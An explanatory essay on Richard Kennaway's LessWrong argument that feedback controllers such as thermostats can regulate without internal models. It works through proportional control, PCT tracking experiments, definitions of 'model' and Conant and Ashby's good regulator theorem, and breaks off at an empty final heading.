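# Kennaway's "Without models": whether a control system can regulate with no internal model

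## What Kennaway claimed, and how a feedback controller works

A feedback controller, such as a room thermostat or a car's cruise control, senses the variable it controls and acts on the difference between the sensed value and a desired one. In 2009 Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist at the University of East Anglia, wrote two posts about feedback controllers for LessWrong, a web forum on rationality. The second, "Without models", argues that a controller can hold a variable steady while containing no model of the thing it controls. This seems to conflict with the well-known good regulator theorem, from which Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that making a model is necessary for good regulation. Kennaway's post does not mention the theorem.

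A common view on the forum was that every successful way of steering the world towards a goal ultimately works by Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. A thermostat keeps a room warm without doing either. In an earlier post, "What is control theory, and why do you need to know about it?", Kennaway asked readers to explain this in Bayesian terms or to explain why no such explanation exists. Some readers replied that the thermostat must have a model, if only an implicit one, and Kennaway wrote "Without models" in response.

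The background to both posts is perceptual control theory (PCT), William Powers's theory that living things act to keep their perceptions at reference values. Powers was a control engineer, and Kennaway came across his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* in the mid-1990s. The theory reverses the usual order of stimulus and response. In an example from Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a person sipping tea gets the cup to the lips every time, although its weight changes with each sip. The muscle forces vary, but the result the drinker perceives stays constant. In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) stated the rule that a control system controls its input and not its output, and conceded that the theory was still a minority position in the behavioural sciences. Kennaway was much more confident about it on LessWrong. But the argument about thermostats does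 not need PCT to be true, because whether a thermostat contains a model does not depend on which theory of people is right.

### The three claims

Kennaway claims that a controller can work without a model of what it controls, without knowledge of the disturbances, and without predicting anything. Newcomers to the subject, the post says, nearly always suppose that a controller needs a model of the process to calculate which action will have the desired effect, and that it must also measure the disturbances or, ideally, predict them.

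All three claims are about what control *requires*, so one working controller that has no model, doesn't sense disturbances and doesn't predict is enough to establish them. Kennaway grants that engineers build controllers that do have these features, and that these are sometimes better, but their existence doesn't refute the claims.

Kennaway also grants that the designer has a model. Whoever builds a thermostat must know that the heating should come on when the room is cold, not when it is hot, and must provide a strong enough heater. Whoever tunes a cruise control must account for how the engine responds to the accelerator. Kennaway claims only that this knowledge stays with the designer, and compares this to evolution, where how an organism came to be is a separate question from how it works. By a "model" Kennaway means signals inside the system that someone designed to relate to each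 other as the corresponding properties of the world do. Readers disputed this definition at once.

### The parts of the loop

The *plant* is the thing being controlled, here a room or a car. The *perception*, p, is the controller's sensed value of the variable it controls, such as the temperature at the thermostat's sensor or the car's measured speed. The *reference*, r, is the value of p that the owner or driver has set the controller to maintain. The *output*, o, is the controller's action on its surroundings. The thermostat switches the heating, and the cruise control moves the throttle. The *disturbance*, d, is anything other than the output that changes the controlled variable, such as sunshine through a window, a headwind or a hill.

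A simple thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another. A cruise control can respond more smoothly by using a proportional controller, whose output is the error r − p multiplied by a constant called the *gain*. The more general PID controller adds three terms, one proportional to the error, one to its accumulated sum over time (the integral) and one to its rate of change (the derivative).

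Neither device has a wire that carries d. One of the post's exercises illustrates this. A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, the air outside is at 10, and somebody puts a candle next to the thermostat that keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The sensor still cycles between 20 and 21, but the rest of the room falls to between 15 and 16. The thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor, and controls the room's temperature only to the extent that the two agree. Kennaway (2015) returns to the candle in *When causation does not imply correlation*, noting that to someone unaware of the thermostat, lighting a candle would appear to cool the room, and that they might look for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles. The furnace has no such mechanism. A candle, a crowd of people and a warm day all affect the thermostat only by raising its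 sensor's reading.

### A controller worked through

The sixth and last exercise in the post is the one with the mathematics in it. The controller and its surroundings obey

o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = k·o + d

Here c is the gain, and k is a property of the plant, namely how fast p changes for each unit of output. In a car, k would be the acceleration that a unit of throttle gives, and d would be the pull of a slope. Only the first line describes the controller, and it contains neither k nor d. Kennaway asks how fast and how accurately this controller rejects the disturbance.

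Putting the first line into the second gives

dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d

If r and d are constant, p stops changing when kc(r − p) = −d, which gives p = r + d/(kc). Let q be the difference between p and this resting value. Then dq/dt = −kc·q, so q(t) = q(0)·e^(−kct). Any departure from the resting value therefore decays at the rate kc, shrinking by about 63 per cent in each interval of 1/(kc). Substituting the resting value of p into the controller's rule gives o = c × (−d/(kc)) = −d/k.

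An engineer who knew the disturbance d and the plant's response k would calculate an output of −d/k to cancel the disturbance. The controller reaches the same output without using either number. Whenever k·o does not cancel d, p moves, which changes the output, and the output keeps changing until the two cancel.

With k = 1, c = 10, d = 5 and r = 20, and with time in seconds, p settles at 20.5 and the output at −5. The half-unit error remains because a purely proportional controller produces output only when there is an error, so opposing a steady disturbance takes a steady error. (An integral term would remove it.) Raising the gain to c = 100 brings p to 20.05, with the output still at −5. If c is 10 and k doubles, with no change to the controller, p settles at 20.25 and the output at −2.5. The output halves because each unit of it now has twice the effect on p. If r climbs steadily by m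 units a second and there is no disturbance, p climbs at the same speed and stays m/(kc) behind r.

Most people imagine a different device, a cause-controlled regulator, which senses the source of a disturbance and acts before the controlled variable changes. Engineers call this feedforward. In the same plant it would measure d, look up k, and put out −d/k. If both values are exact, the regulation is perfect. But if the measurement reads 4.9 when the disturbance is 5, a net push of 0.1 remains, so p drifts by 6 units in a minute and keeps going. If k doubles and the regulator still uses the old value, it pushes with twice the force needed and drives p down by 5 units every second. Kennaway points out, in a digression on disturbances, that in a plant that accumulates its inputs, as this one does, any error in measuring the disturbance becomes an error in p that grows with time. On this account,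 sensing disturbances can improve a controller but cannot replace sensing the controlled variable itself.

In the same paper, Kennaway simulated a close variant of the controller above, with the accumulation in the controller instead of the plant, for 1,000 seconds against a randomly drifting disturbance. The correlation between output and disturbance was −0.999, although the controller never sensed the disturbance. The output was driven only by the perception, yet the correlation between those two was 0.002. It was near zero because, with r at zero, the output is the running total of −p, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation, over a long run, with its own rate of change. Very small deviations in p accumulate in the output to form a mirror image of the disturbance.

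### Where it breaks

The calculations above assume that k is positive. If k is −1 instead, because an installer has crossed two wires, and c is still 10, p still has a resting value, at 19.5, but departures from it grow as e^(10t) instead of shrinking. Starting at 20, half a unit away, p is about 11,000 units away after one second. So the controller can work without information about the size of k, but its design must match the sign of k. The sign is a fact about the plant, and somebody or something has to get it right before the loop is closed. Kennaway assigns this to the designer, as in the remark about the heating coming on when it is cold.

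A controller's output also has a limit. Holding p steady against d = 5 takes an output of −5. If the actuator can produce only −4, p rises by one unit a second for as long as the disturbance lasts. Kennaway's examples are a heating thermostat when the air outside is warmer than the set temperature, and a cruise control on a steep enough descent. Both devices keep applying the same rule when they fail. Kennaway takes this as a sign that they had made no prediction for the failure to contradict.

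Delay also limits the controller. If the output takes a time τ to reach the plant, the departure q of p from its resting value obeys dq/dt = −kc·q(t − τ), so each correction depends on the value of p a time τ earlier. At the edge of stability, q swings back and forth without growing or dying away. A swing of the form cos(ωt) satisfies the equation when ω = kc and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, ωτ = π/2. If kc is any larger, the corrections arrive so late that they make the swing grow. The loop is therefore stable only if kc is below π/(2τ), which is about 15.7 for a delay of 0.1 seconds.

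The delay limits how accurate the controller can be. The standing error is d/(kc), so with d = 5 it cannot fall below about 0.32, whatever the gain. An engineer would also avoid gains near the stability limit, where the swings take a long time to die out. Kennaway's rule of thumb is to keep the gain below about one over the delay, which here gives a limit of kc = 10 and an error of 0.5. Avoiding overshoot altogether would require kc to stay under about 3.7, which would raise the error to nearly 1.4. The figure of 20.05 at c = 100 is achievable only if the delay is under about 0.016 seconds.

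With delay, the controller can also fail when the engine changes. If c = 10, doubling k raises kc from 10 to 20, which only improved control in the plant without delay. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, 20 is above the stability limit of 15.7, so the loop oscillates with growing amplitude. The controller can fairly be said to contain "no knowledge of the plant", but its gain c must still suit the plant at least roughly, and the higher c is set for accuracy, the less room there is to be wrong about k.

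### A robot built from such loops

Kennaway uses a simulated walking robot as evidence that the approach works beyond the easy case of one variable and one loop. The six-legged version contains 44 proportional controllers, according to the 2009 post. It crosses uneven ground, withstands a simulated wind it cannot sense, and finds food particles by comparing the scent at its two antennae. Nothing in the program represents hills, but Kennaway reports that people who see the robot go round one assume it planned the route.

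Kennaway (1999), in *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT*, describes an earlier and smaller version called Archy. Each of its six legs has three joint movements, and each movement has a PID controller that senses how fast the joint is turning and applies a torque. Six higher-level controllers control the body's height, its forward and sideways position over the feet, its heading, its pitch and its roll. Their outputs only set the references of the lower 18 controllers, through a fixed table whose entries are all 1, 0 or −1. For example, when the body is too low, the height controller's output swings all the shoulders down and opens all the elbows.

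If something presses on Archy's back, the legs push up harder and the body hardly moves. If the user switches off the height controller under that load, the robot drops to the ground, and when the user switches it on again, the robot lifts itself back to where it was. Archy can also keep control of its body with some legs disabled, as long as enough remain to balance on. It walks by a fixed routine of lifting pairs of feet and putting them down further forward. This moves the centre of the footprint ahead of the body, and the position controller corrects the difference by moving the body forward. Archy can climb a short staircase this way and come down the other side towards a landmark, with no sensor or signal for stairs.

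Archy existed only in a simulation that made control easier, because the feet jumped to their new positions instantly and the legs had no mass. But the idea does not rest on this program alone. In *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, Barter and Yin (2021) later reported that a robot with the same kind of layered design controlled its posture and walked under unpredictable disturbances, with no training and no calculation of limb geometry.

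The designer contributed quite a lot to Archy. The table of ones and minus ones plays the same role as the sign of k, setting which way each joint must turn to correct each kind of error. Kennaway guessed the gains and then adjusted them by trial and error. Archy at first could not climb the stairs because it held its body level with respect to gravity, and Kennaway fixed this by redefining pitch and roll relative to the plane of the feet. The 1999 paper says that Archy has no model of its surroundings or of itself, but the 2009 post says that it has no model "of anything but its own geometry", because the later program works out the positions of the feet from the joint angles and the lengths of the limbs. This is a real exception by Kennaway's own definition, but a small one, since the ground, the wind and the robot's own mass still have no counterpart in the control program.

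### People at a tracking task

As Kennaway says, whether living things work this way is an empirical question. The usual PCT experiment is a tracking task. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) had one person move a handle, in 60-second runs, to keep a cursor level with a target that travelled up and down a screen. They then compared the handle's path with the predictions of three computer models.

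In the first phase, the target moved at a constant speed and the handle alone moved the cursor. Bourbon and Powers used this phase to fit the models and then froze them. In the second phase, the target's speed changed at random. In the third, a smoothed random disturbance also moved the cursor, so its position was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance, which the person could not see. Bourbon and Powers generated the models' predictions for the last two phases before the person attempted them, and the person had no practice.

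The control model is one that the earlier equations have already covered. Its perception is the gap between cursor and target, and its handle moves at a speed proportional to the error, with a fitted gain of 8.64 per second. The stimulus-response model moves the handle in proportion to the target. The third, which the paper calls the cognitive model, replays the movement that it learned in the first phase. The correlations between predicted and actual handle positions were these:

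| Phase | Control model | Stimulus-response model | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular target | .989 | .977 | .977 |
| 2. Target speed varies | .981 | .989 | .230 |
| 3. Hidden disturbance added | .996 | .296 | .119 |

In the third phase, the person kept the cursor on the target (the two correlated at .940) by moving the handle almost exactly opposite to the invisible disturbance (a correlation of −.992). Kennaway reports scoring −.987 on a similar task while writing the first LessWrong post.

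The experiment shows that a control loop without an internal model is sufficient to reproduce this behaviour, but not that the person had no internal model. The fit of .996 is very good for a simple model with two adjustable constants, and the hidden disturbance rules out anything that works by reacting to the target or replaying a plan. But there was one participant, and the competing models were weak ones built by supporters of PCT. The cognitive model had no feedback at all. Bourbon and Powers say that letting it check its plan against what it currently perceives would turn it into a control system. That is true, but it would be a control system with an internal model, and the experiment did not test one. A later review, *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020), lists model comparisons among the work the field should do next.

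The simple loop did fail in a different experiment. As Powers recalled in a 1995 posting, reprinted with the Bourbon and Powers paper, he and Richard Marken secretly reversed the connection between handle and cursor partway through a run, which amounts to flipping the sign of k. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both ran away from the target along much the same exponential curve. After that, only the person recovered. Powers and Marken then added a second level of control to the model that detects a runaway and reverses the sign of the first level's action. In a thermostat, the designer chooses that sign. With the second level added, the model matched the person again.

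## What counts as a model

Most of the argument under Kennaway's posts was about the word "model". Kennaway's definition requires signals that relate to each other in the same way as the "corresponding" properties of the world. In a comment, Kennaway defined a model more generally as a piece of mathematics whose quantities correspond to properties of some other thing, and whose mathematical relationships correspond to physical ones.

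The clearest example of a model is found in the controllers that textbooks call model-based. Their diagrams include a block, labelled as a model of the plant, that calculates how the plant should respond to the controller's output. A scaled-down wing in a wind tunnel does the same job physically instead of mathematically. Kennaway's counterexamples suit or respond to other things without resembling them. A hammer is not a model of a nail, a keycard is not a model of the doors it opens, and an eye is not a model of the photons that reach it. Kennaway admits to having no concise formula that correctly separates models from other things, but suggests looking towards isomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure.

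Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, objected that the word "corresponding" was loose enough for a thermostat to count as having a model, because its thermometer reading corresponds to the room's temperature. But the definition requires signals that relate *to each other* in the right way, and a single reading has no other signal to relate to. A proportional controller is a better test because it has several signals. The plant obeys dp/dt = k·o + d, so a model of the plant would have to reproduce that relation at least roughly, taking an output and returning a change in p. The controller's rule, o = c(r − p), goes the other way, from perception to output, and nothing in the plant corresponds to it.

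### Mutual information

The commenter SilasBarta proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing about one reduces uncertainty about the other. Someone who can look at the controller then needs a shorter message to describe its environment. By this definition, a thermostat has a model of the room, because you can infer a good deal about the room from its sensor reading.

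SilasBarta's best argument was that everyone calls a computer model of an aircraft a model, even though it is physically some hardware with its switches set a certain way and yields no predictions until a person interprets it. SilasBarta also thought isomorphism was too strict a standard, since models are usually imperfect.

Kennaway replied that mutual information is a different concept from a model and already has its own name, and that people invoke it only when shown a working system without a model. Kennaway listed five control textbooks and read them all as using "model" to mean something similar in structure to the plant. Kennaway added that anyone who wanted to replace that concept with mutual information would have to rebuild control theory on it and produce designs at least as good.

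SilasBarta is right that a model need not make predictions by itself and need not be perfect. But mutual information is far too weak a test for having a model. It is symmetric, so if the thermostat has a model of the room, the room also has a model of the thermostat. A controller can also acquire mutual information just by working. In Kennaway's simulation, the output correlated at −0.999 with a disturbance that the controller never sensed. If both signals are roughly Gaussian, their mutual information is −½·log₂(1 − 0.999²), or about 4.5 bits. The output mirrored the disturbance because the loop was holding p steady, so this information is a result of good control and can't be a precondition for it.

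Control theory uses mutual information, which is a reason to measure it but not to call it a model. The LessWrong post *when bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a 2004 result by Touchette and Lloyd that uses mutual information to compare controllers that sense their surroundings with those that don't.

There was little disagreement about the devices themselves. SilasBarta restated Kennaway's point as the claim that a controller needs mutual information with only part of its environment, accepted it, and added that people usually overestimate how much a controller has to model.

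### One value that tracks another

Some thermostats sense temperature with a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. One could call its curvature a model of the temperature. A programmer in the thread took roughly this view, arguing that a stored value becomes a model of something once other parts of the system depend on it.

Kennaway was willing to call the bimetallic strip in a thermostat a model, but a trivial one. A thermometer with the same strip controls nothing. The thermostat controls the room's temperature because it also has a switching rule, which is not a model of anything.

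This reply shows that the strip doesn't explain control by itself, but not that the strip is irrelevant, since a thermostat with a broken sensor doesn't work either. The one-value definition leaves nothing to dispute. A feedback controller is by definition a device that senses the variable it controls, so "every feedback controller contains a model" would mean only that every feedback controller has a sensor, which Kennaway never denied.

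Philosophers had already had much the same argument about James Watt's centrifugal governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. In 1995 Tim van Gelder used it to argue that a system can behave intelligently without internal representations. Bechtel explains in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that the governor has hinged arms on a spindle attached to the engine's flywheel. The arms swing outwards as the wheel speeds up, and a linkage from them then begins to close the steam valve. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a valve setting. In Watt's device the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and equations can describe the pair without treating the arm angle as a symbol for anything. The angle correlates with the engine's speed, but van Gelder thought that correlation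 alone did not make it a representation.

William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms does represent the speed. One function of a representation is to stand in for something outside the system, and the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed when the linkage moves the valve. This test is stricter than mutual information because it requires some part of the system to use the signal. Kennaway's point about the thermometer doesn't apply to it, because nothing inside a thermometer uses the bend of the strip the way a thermostat's switch does.

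Bechtel's claim that the governor contains a representation is compatible with Kennaway's claim that a controller can regulate without a model. The arm angle represents the engine's present speed, but no part of the governor represents the load on the engine or how much the speed will change when the valve moves. The governor therefore represents one quantity but has no model of the plant.

### The designer's model

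Many commenters pointed out that somebody had to understand rooms and heaters to build a thermostat that works. One compared the thermostat to a person who repeats a decision that worked before without reasoning it through again, where the earlier reasoning still explains the success. Another, who helped to teach sailing, said beginners steer too timidly or swing back and forth across the course until they learn from the boat's responses how far to move the tiller. On this view, a well-chosen gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds to an error, is stored evidence about the system being controlled.

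Kennaway replied that a controller does not contain a model just because its designer used one. Once installed, the controller works only through what the designer put into it, whatever the reasons for putting it there.

The designer's model cannot be part of a thermostat's mechanism, because a physically identical thermostat assembled by luck would keep the room just as warm. That model does explain why the thermostats that exist tend to work. As one commenter noted, the device also retains some information from its design, because its wiring matches the sign of the plant's response. This is one bit of information about the plant, but it is held in a fixed connection, not a signal, and the connection has no internal relations that could match anything outside.

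The sailing students are a harder case because they do their own tuning. Whatever they learn about the boat ends up in the same system that steers it, so we can't attribute that knowledge to a separate designer.

### Implicit models

Kennaway dismissed the suggestion that a thermostat has an *implicit* model, writing that in this context "implicit" is "indistinguishable from 'not'". A commenter thought this unfair. The commenter meant that a system has an implicit model if another system that actually used that model would behave the same way. This idea is useful for repairing a machine that someone else designed, because one can work out what the design assumes about the world and then look for the assumption that is false.

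Another commenter expressed the idea mathematically, using linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. In an LQG problem, the plant responds in proportion to what acts on it, the penalty for errors and effort grows with their squares, and the noise is Gaussian. Baltieri and Buckley (2020) describe the standard solution as a Kalman-Bucy filter, which estimates the plant's hidden state from noisy readings, combined with a linear quadratic regulator, which uses the estimate to choose the action. The filter performs Bayesian updating and contains a model of the plant in Kennaway's own sense.

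The commenter argued that this ideal Bayesian solution is a linear controller, and that extra calculation could not improve average performance in a problem of this kind. If a full Bayesian reasoner took over from the optimal linear controller halfway through, it would need only the present signals and the controller's internal state, not the record of past readings. One can translate that internal state into the reasoner's beliefs and back. The commenter therefore concluded that the linear controller and the plant together already do all the reasoning that would affect the output. The commenter thought this could apply even to a PID controller under suitable conditions, with the integral term storing part of what the reasoner would believe.

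A small example makes the argument easier to judge. Take the plant dp/dt = k·o + d, with the reference at zero, a disturbance of pure random noise and a noisy sensor. The LQG controller keeps an estimate, x, of the controlled variable:

dx/dt = k·o + L(p − x)

o = −Kx

Here p is the noisy reading. K depends on how the owner weighs errors against effort, and L on how large the disturbance is compared with the noise in the sensor. The term k·o is a model of the plant, because it works out how the variable should respond to the controller's own output. But x always equals −o/K, so the two lines reduce to one:

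do/dt = −(kK + L)·o − KL·p

An engineer could build this as a single smoothing circuit with two constants. It would behave identically, but it would have no identifiable part that calculates the plant's response.

The commenter asked Kennaway about exactly this situation: if a controller is equivalent to one with a separate model inside, does it still have no model? By Kennaway's definition it may well have none, since the definition concerns what is inside the device and not how the device behaves. That is a reasonable way to use the word. Two calculators can give the same products although one multiplies and the other looks up a table. (The circuit is not quite a clean case for Kennaway, because its output is still the estimate x multiplied by −K. The estimate survives, and only the separate calculation of k·o has gone.)

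A bigger problem for the implicit model is that it is not unique. The circuit's two constants are 25 and 50 if k = 2, K = 10 and L = 5, and also if k = 3, K = 5 and L = 10. The same circuit is therefore optimal for two different plants, provided that the second has a higher weight on effort and a larger disturbance relative to the sensor's noise. With a perfect sensor, even less of the plant is recoverable. The best controller is then o = −Kp, and the best size for K is the square root of the ratio of the weight on squared error to the weight on squared effort. This controller depends on the sign of k but not on its size.

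The commenter conceded that one linear controller can be optimal for many problems, so one must assume the costs and the behaviour of the reference signal before inferring the controller's implicit model of the plant and the disturbances. The commenter also granted that the ideal reasoner in an LQG problem could not adjust to a change in the plant, because it would assign such a change zero probability.

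The conditions for optimality are also demanding. One of those listed in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) is that the controller has information about all the forces acting on the system, including external disturbances. A cruise control is not given the slope of the road, so the designer would have to add slope to the quantities it estimates. The argument doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, because switching on and off is not a linear rule.

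An implicit model of this kind is best understood as a description that an analyst fits to a controller after making some assumptions. Such a description can help explain the controller's behavior. For example, the commenter said that a proportional controller lags behind a steadily climbing reference because it implicitly predicts no further climb on average. But the lag also follows directly from o = c(r − p), which contains no prediction.

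### Two controllers with models inside

Practically every working controller has a model under the looser definitions, so those definitions don't help an engineer tell one design from another. Kennaway's definition does, because it excludes the thermostat and the PID controller but includes the Smith predictor and the model-reference adaptive controller, both of which a commenter called i77 raised as test cases.

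A Smith predictor simulates the plant to offset a delay, such as the time τ that the controller's output takes to reach the plant. A delay of this kind limits the gain of a simple proportional loop. For the plant used here, the predictor adds up the controller's output over the last τ seconds, multiplies the total by k and adds the result to p. This gives P, the value p would have after all the output already sent had arrived, if there were no further disturbance. The controller then acts on P instead of p. Since dP/dt = k·o + d contains no delay, the loop is stable at any gain if the simulation is exact.

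This is a model in Kennaway's sense, because the calculated change corresponds to a change that is about to happen in the plant. It has drawbacks that the plain controller lacks. The simulation leaves out the disturbance, so a steady disturbance d adds an error of dτ, whatever the gain. With d = 5, a delay of 0.1 seconds, k = 1 and c = 100, the total error is 0.55, slightly worse than a plain proportional controller achieves at a safe gain of 10. The predictor does respond much faster to a change in the reference, but if the real k is three times the simulated one, this high-gain loop oscillates with growing amplitude.

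A model-reference adaptive controller contains a description of how the controlled system should respond, and adjusts its own gains until the real response matches. If errors should shrink at a rate of 10 per second, the controller has to bring kc to 10, and if k doubles, it has to halve c. This model describes the desired behaviour, not the plant as it is, though the two coincide once the adjustment succeeds.

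i77 argued that an engineer who tunes a PID controller does the same job as this adjusting mechanism, so that every control system includes a model, sometimes located in a person. Kennaway agreed that the adaptive controller as a whole contains a model and that the engineer has one, but refused to move from there to a model in the PID controller.

One can test the difference between the two cases by changing the plant and checking the gain in each controller. This is one answer to Nesov's question about what anyone would expect to observe differently if a controller had no model. If the engine becomes twice as responsive, the gain in the adaptive controller should fall by half, whereas the gain in a simple cruise control will stay where the designer set it. The gain can therefore be a record of the plant in the adaptive controller, even if the same number is just a setting in the cruise control.

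Learning a model while controlling can cause a problem called bursting, which Kennaway has discussed. Good control hides much of the plant's natural behaviour, so the adaptive part may have too little data to estimate all its parameters. The estimates then drift until control fails. The plant swings about, which reveals more of its behaviour, and the estimates recover until the cycle repeats.

### Models in the brain

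Kennaway left the question of whether brains contain models to experiment. Kennaway thought that the knee-jerk reflex has none, and that some skills that seem to require prediction may not. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the direction to the ball stays constant, without working out where it will land. A commenter asked about the fielder who sees that the ball is out of reach and gives up, which does look like a prediction. People can obviously make models, but in 2009 Kennaway saw no reason to think that brains generally work by using them.

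"Without models" itself linked to a paper called *Internal models in the cerebellum*. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to coordinate movement. There is a good engineering reason to look for models there, because signals from the limbs take time to reach the brain, and the Smith predictor solves the problem of such delays. Miall and colleagues compared the two in a 1993 paper, *Is the Cerebellum a Smith Predictor?* Baltieri and Buckley note that LQG control has also become a common framework in neuroscience for theories of movement that use forward and inverse models. A forward model predicts the result of a motor command, and an inverse model works out the command for a desired result.

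Miall and colleagues (2007) tested the idea in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*. People moved one arm slowly sideways and then, at a signal, reached quickly for a target. When the experimenters disrupted the cerebellum with magnetic stimulation just before the reach, people missed, as if they had planned the movement from where the hand had been about 138 milliseconds earlier. One would expect this if the cerebellum normally brings delayed information up to date. The experiment doesn't show how the cells do this.

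Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence. In *Learning to expect the unexpected*, Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015) studied cells in the monkey cerebellum that respond when something else moves the animal's head, but respond much less when the animal moves it. The experimenters then changed the resistance to head movements, so a familiar command no longer had its usual result. The cells began to respond to the animal's own movements as if those movements were unexpected, and the response faded as the animal adapted.

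That pattern is hard to explain unless the brain has an internal signal for the expected result of a command and revises it when the result changes. Such a signal would be a model in Kennaway's sense if natural selection can take the place of the designer in his definition. The evidence is for particular movements in which delay matters or the animal must distinguish its own motion from motion imposed on it, so it does not show how the brain controls everything else.

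## What Conant and Ashby proved, and whether it covers feedback controllers

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is narrower than the title. The title implies that Kennaway's thermostat either has a model or is not a good regulator, but the proof relies on a regulator that has information a thermostat lacks.

### The theorem and its proof

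The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system to be regulated, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which S and R determine by a given rule, Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is a set of probabilities, p(R|S), of taking each action in each state. In the paper's example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

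Conant and Ashby first describe success as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes. For the theorem they switch to a different measure, the entropy of Z, which is a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 1.58 bits for three equally likely ones. Conant and Ashby prefer it because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) would give a smaller H(Z).

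Suppose the weather outside a building is cold, mild or hot, each on a third of days, and the regulator can heat, do nothing or cool. The room then turns out like this:

| Weather (S) | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | hot | hot | comfortable |

One regulator cools on hot days and does nothing on mild ones. On cold days it heats three times out of four and otherwise stays off. The room is comfortable with probability 11/12 and cold with probability 1/12, so H(Z) is 0.41 bits.

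The proof begins with a lemma: in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state it sometimes takes an action leading to z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. Let a and b be the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂, with a at least as large as b. Now let the regulator choose the first action slightly more often in that state, so that an amount Δ of probability moves from z₂ to z₁. The entropy changes at the rate

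dH/dΔ = log₂[(b − Δ)/(a + Δ)]

This is negative, because b − Δ is smaller than a + Δ. So the entropy falls, which means the regulator was not optimal. In the example, "comfortable" is already the more likely outcome, so the regulator should heat on every cold day, which reduces the entropy to zero.

An optimal regulator can still vary its actions in a given state as long as the outcome stays the same. On mild days, for example, it could toss a coin to decide between doing nothing and cooling. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. It can be simplified by choosing one of the actions it uses in each state and taking that action every time. This leaves the entropy unchanged and gives each state exactly one action. That completes the proof that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, given by a mapping h from S to R.

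The coin-tossing regulator is just as successful, so the word "every" in the paper's title is wrong even on the paper's own terms. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models.

### What "model" means in the theorem

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h". This is much weaker than Kennaway's definition, because h only has to give each state a single action. It can also give different states the same action. A regulator that cools on both mild and hot days is still one of the simplest optimal ones, although its action doesn't show which kind of day it is. Conant and Ashby's abstract calls the regulator "isomorphic" to the system, which normally implies a one-to-one match, but their proof doesn't establish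 one.

Now suppose the building has a furnace that makes the room hot in any weather. A regulator that runs the furnace every day has zero entropy and uses no randomness, so it is both optimal and as simple as possible. Its action is a constant function of the weather. By the 1970 definitions, this regulator is good and is a model of the weather, even though it ignores the weather and makes the room too hot. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have found Conant and Ashby's definitions of both "model" and "goodness" too loose, and the furnace example illustrates both criticisms.

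Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, relief models, subway maps and a model sailing boat, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They conceded that one might seem able to prove almost any claim, including their title, by adjusting the definitions, but they still thought their own case was worth singling out.

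### From being a model to containing one

In the theorem's sense, whether a regulator *is* a model depends on how its behaviour corresponds to the system's states. The theorem doesn't address whether the regulator *contains* a model, which depends on its parts, because p(R|S) describes only what the regulator does in each state, not how it does it. For example, either a lookup table or a spring could implement h.

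The paper's discussion nevertheless moves from one to the other. Conant and Ashby write that success in regulation implies that "a sufficiently similar model must have been built", whether deliberately or as a by-product of improving the regulator. They had hoped for a proof that would tell neurophysiologists what to look for in the brain, and they end by declaring it settled that the brain "must" model its environment.

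The theorem can't support the abstract's claim that the brain must form models as it learns, because the proof compares finished regulators and doesn't involve learning. The theorem also applies only to regulators that are optimal and free of needless complexity, and nobody has shown that a brain is either. Even if a brain were both, the theorem would show only that its actions are a function of the states of its surroundings, which could also be true of a set of reflexes. The recordings that Brooks, Carriot and Cullen made in the monkey cerebellum are much better evidence that brains contain models, because they come from inside the brain.

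Later writers often state the theorem in the stronger form. According to *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists several works in neuroscience and psychology that rely on the theorem or related results. It also lists a paper of advice for robotics students, which cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

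*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also uses the phrase "must contain a model", and says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. But in the theorem, room temperature is the outcome, Z. The regulator is supposed to be a model of S, which here would be the weather and anything else that disturbs the room. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) more carefully treats the claim about models as Conant and Ashby's interpretation of their theorem, and describes the premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

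### A regulator that sees everything

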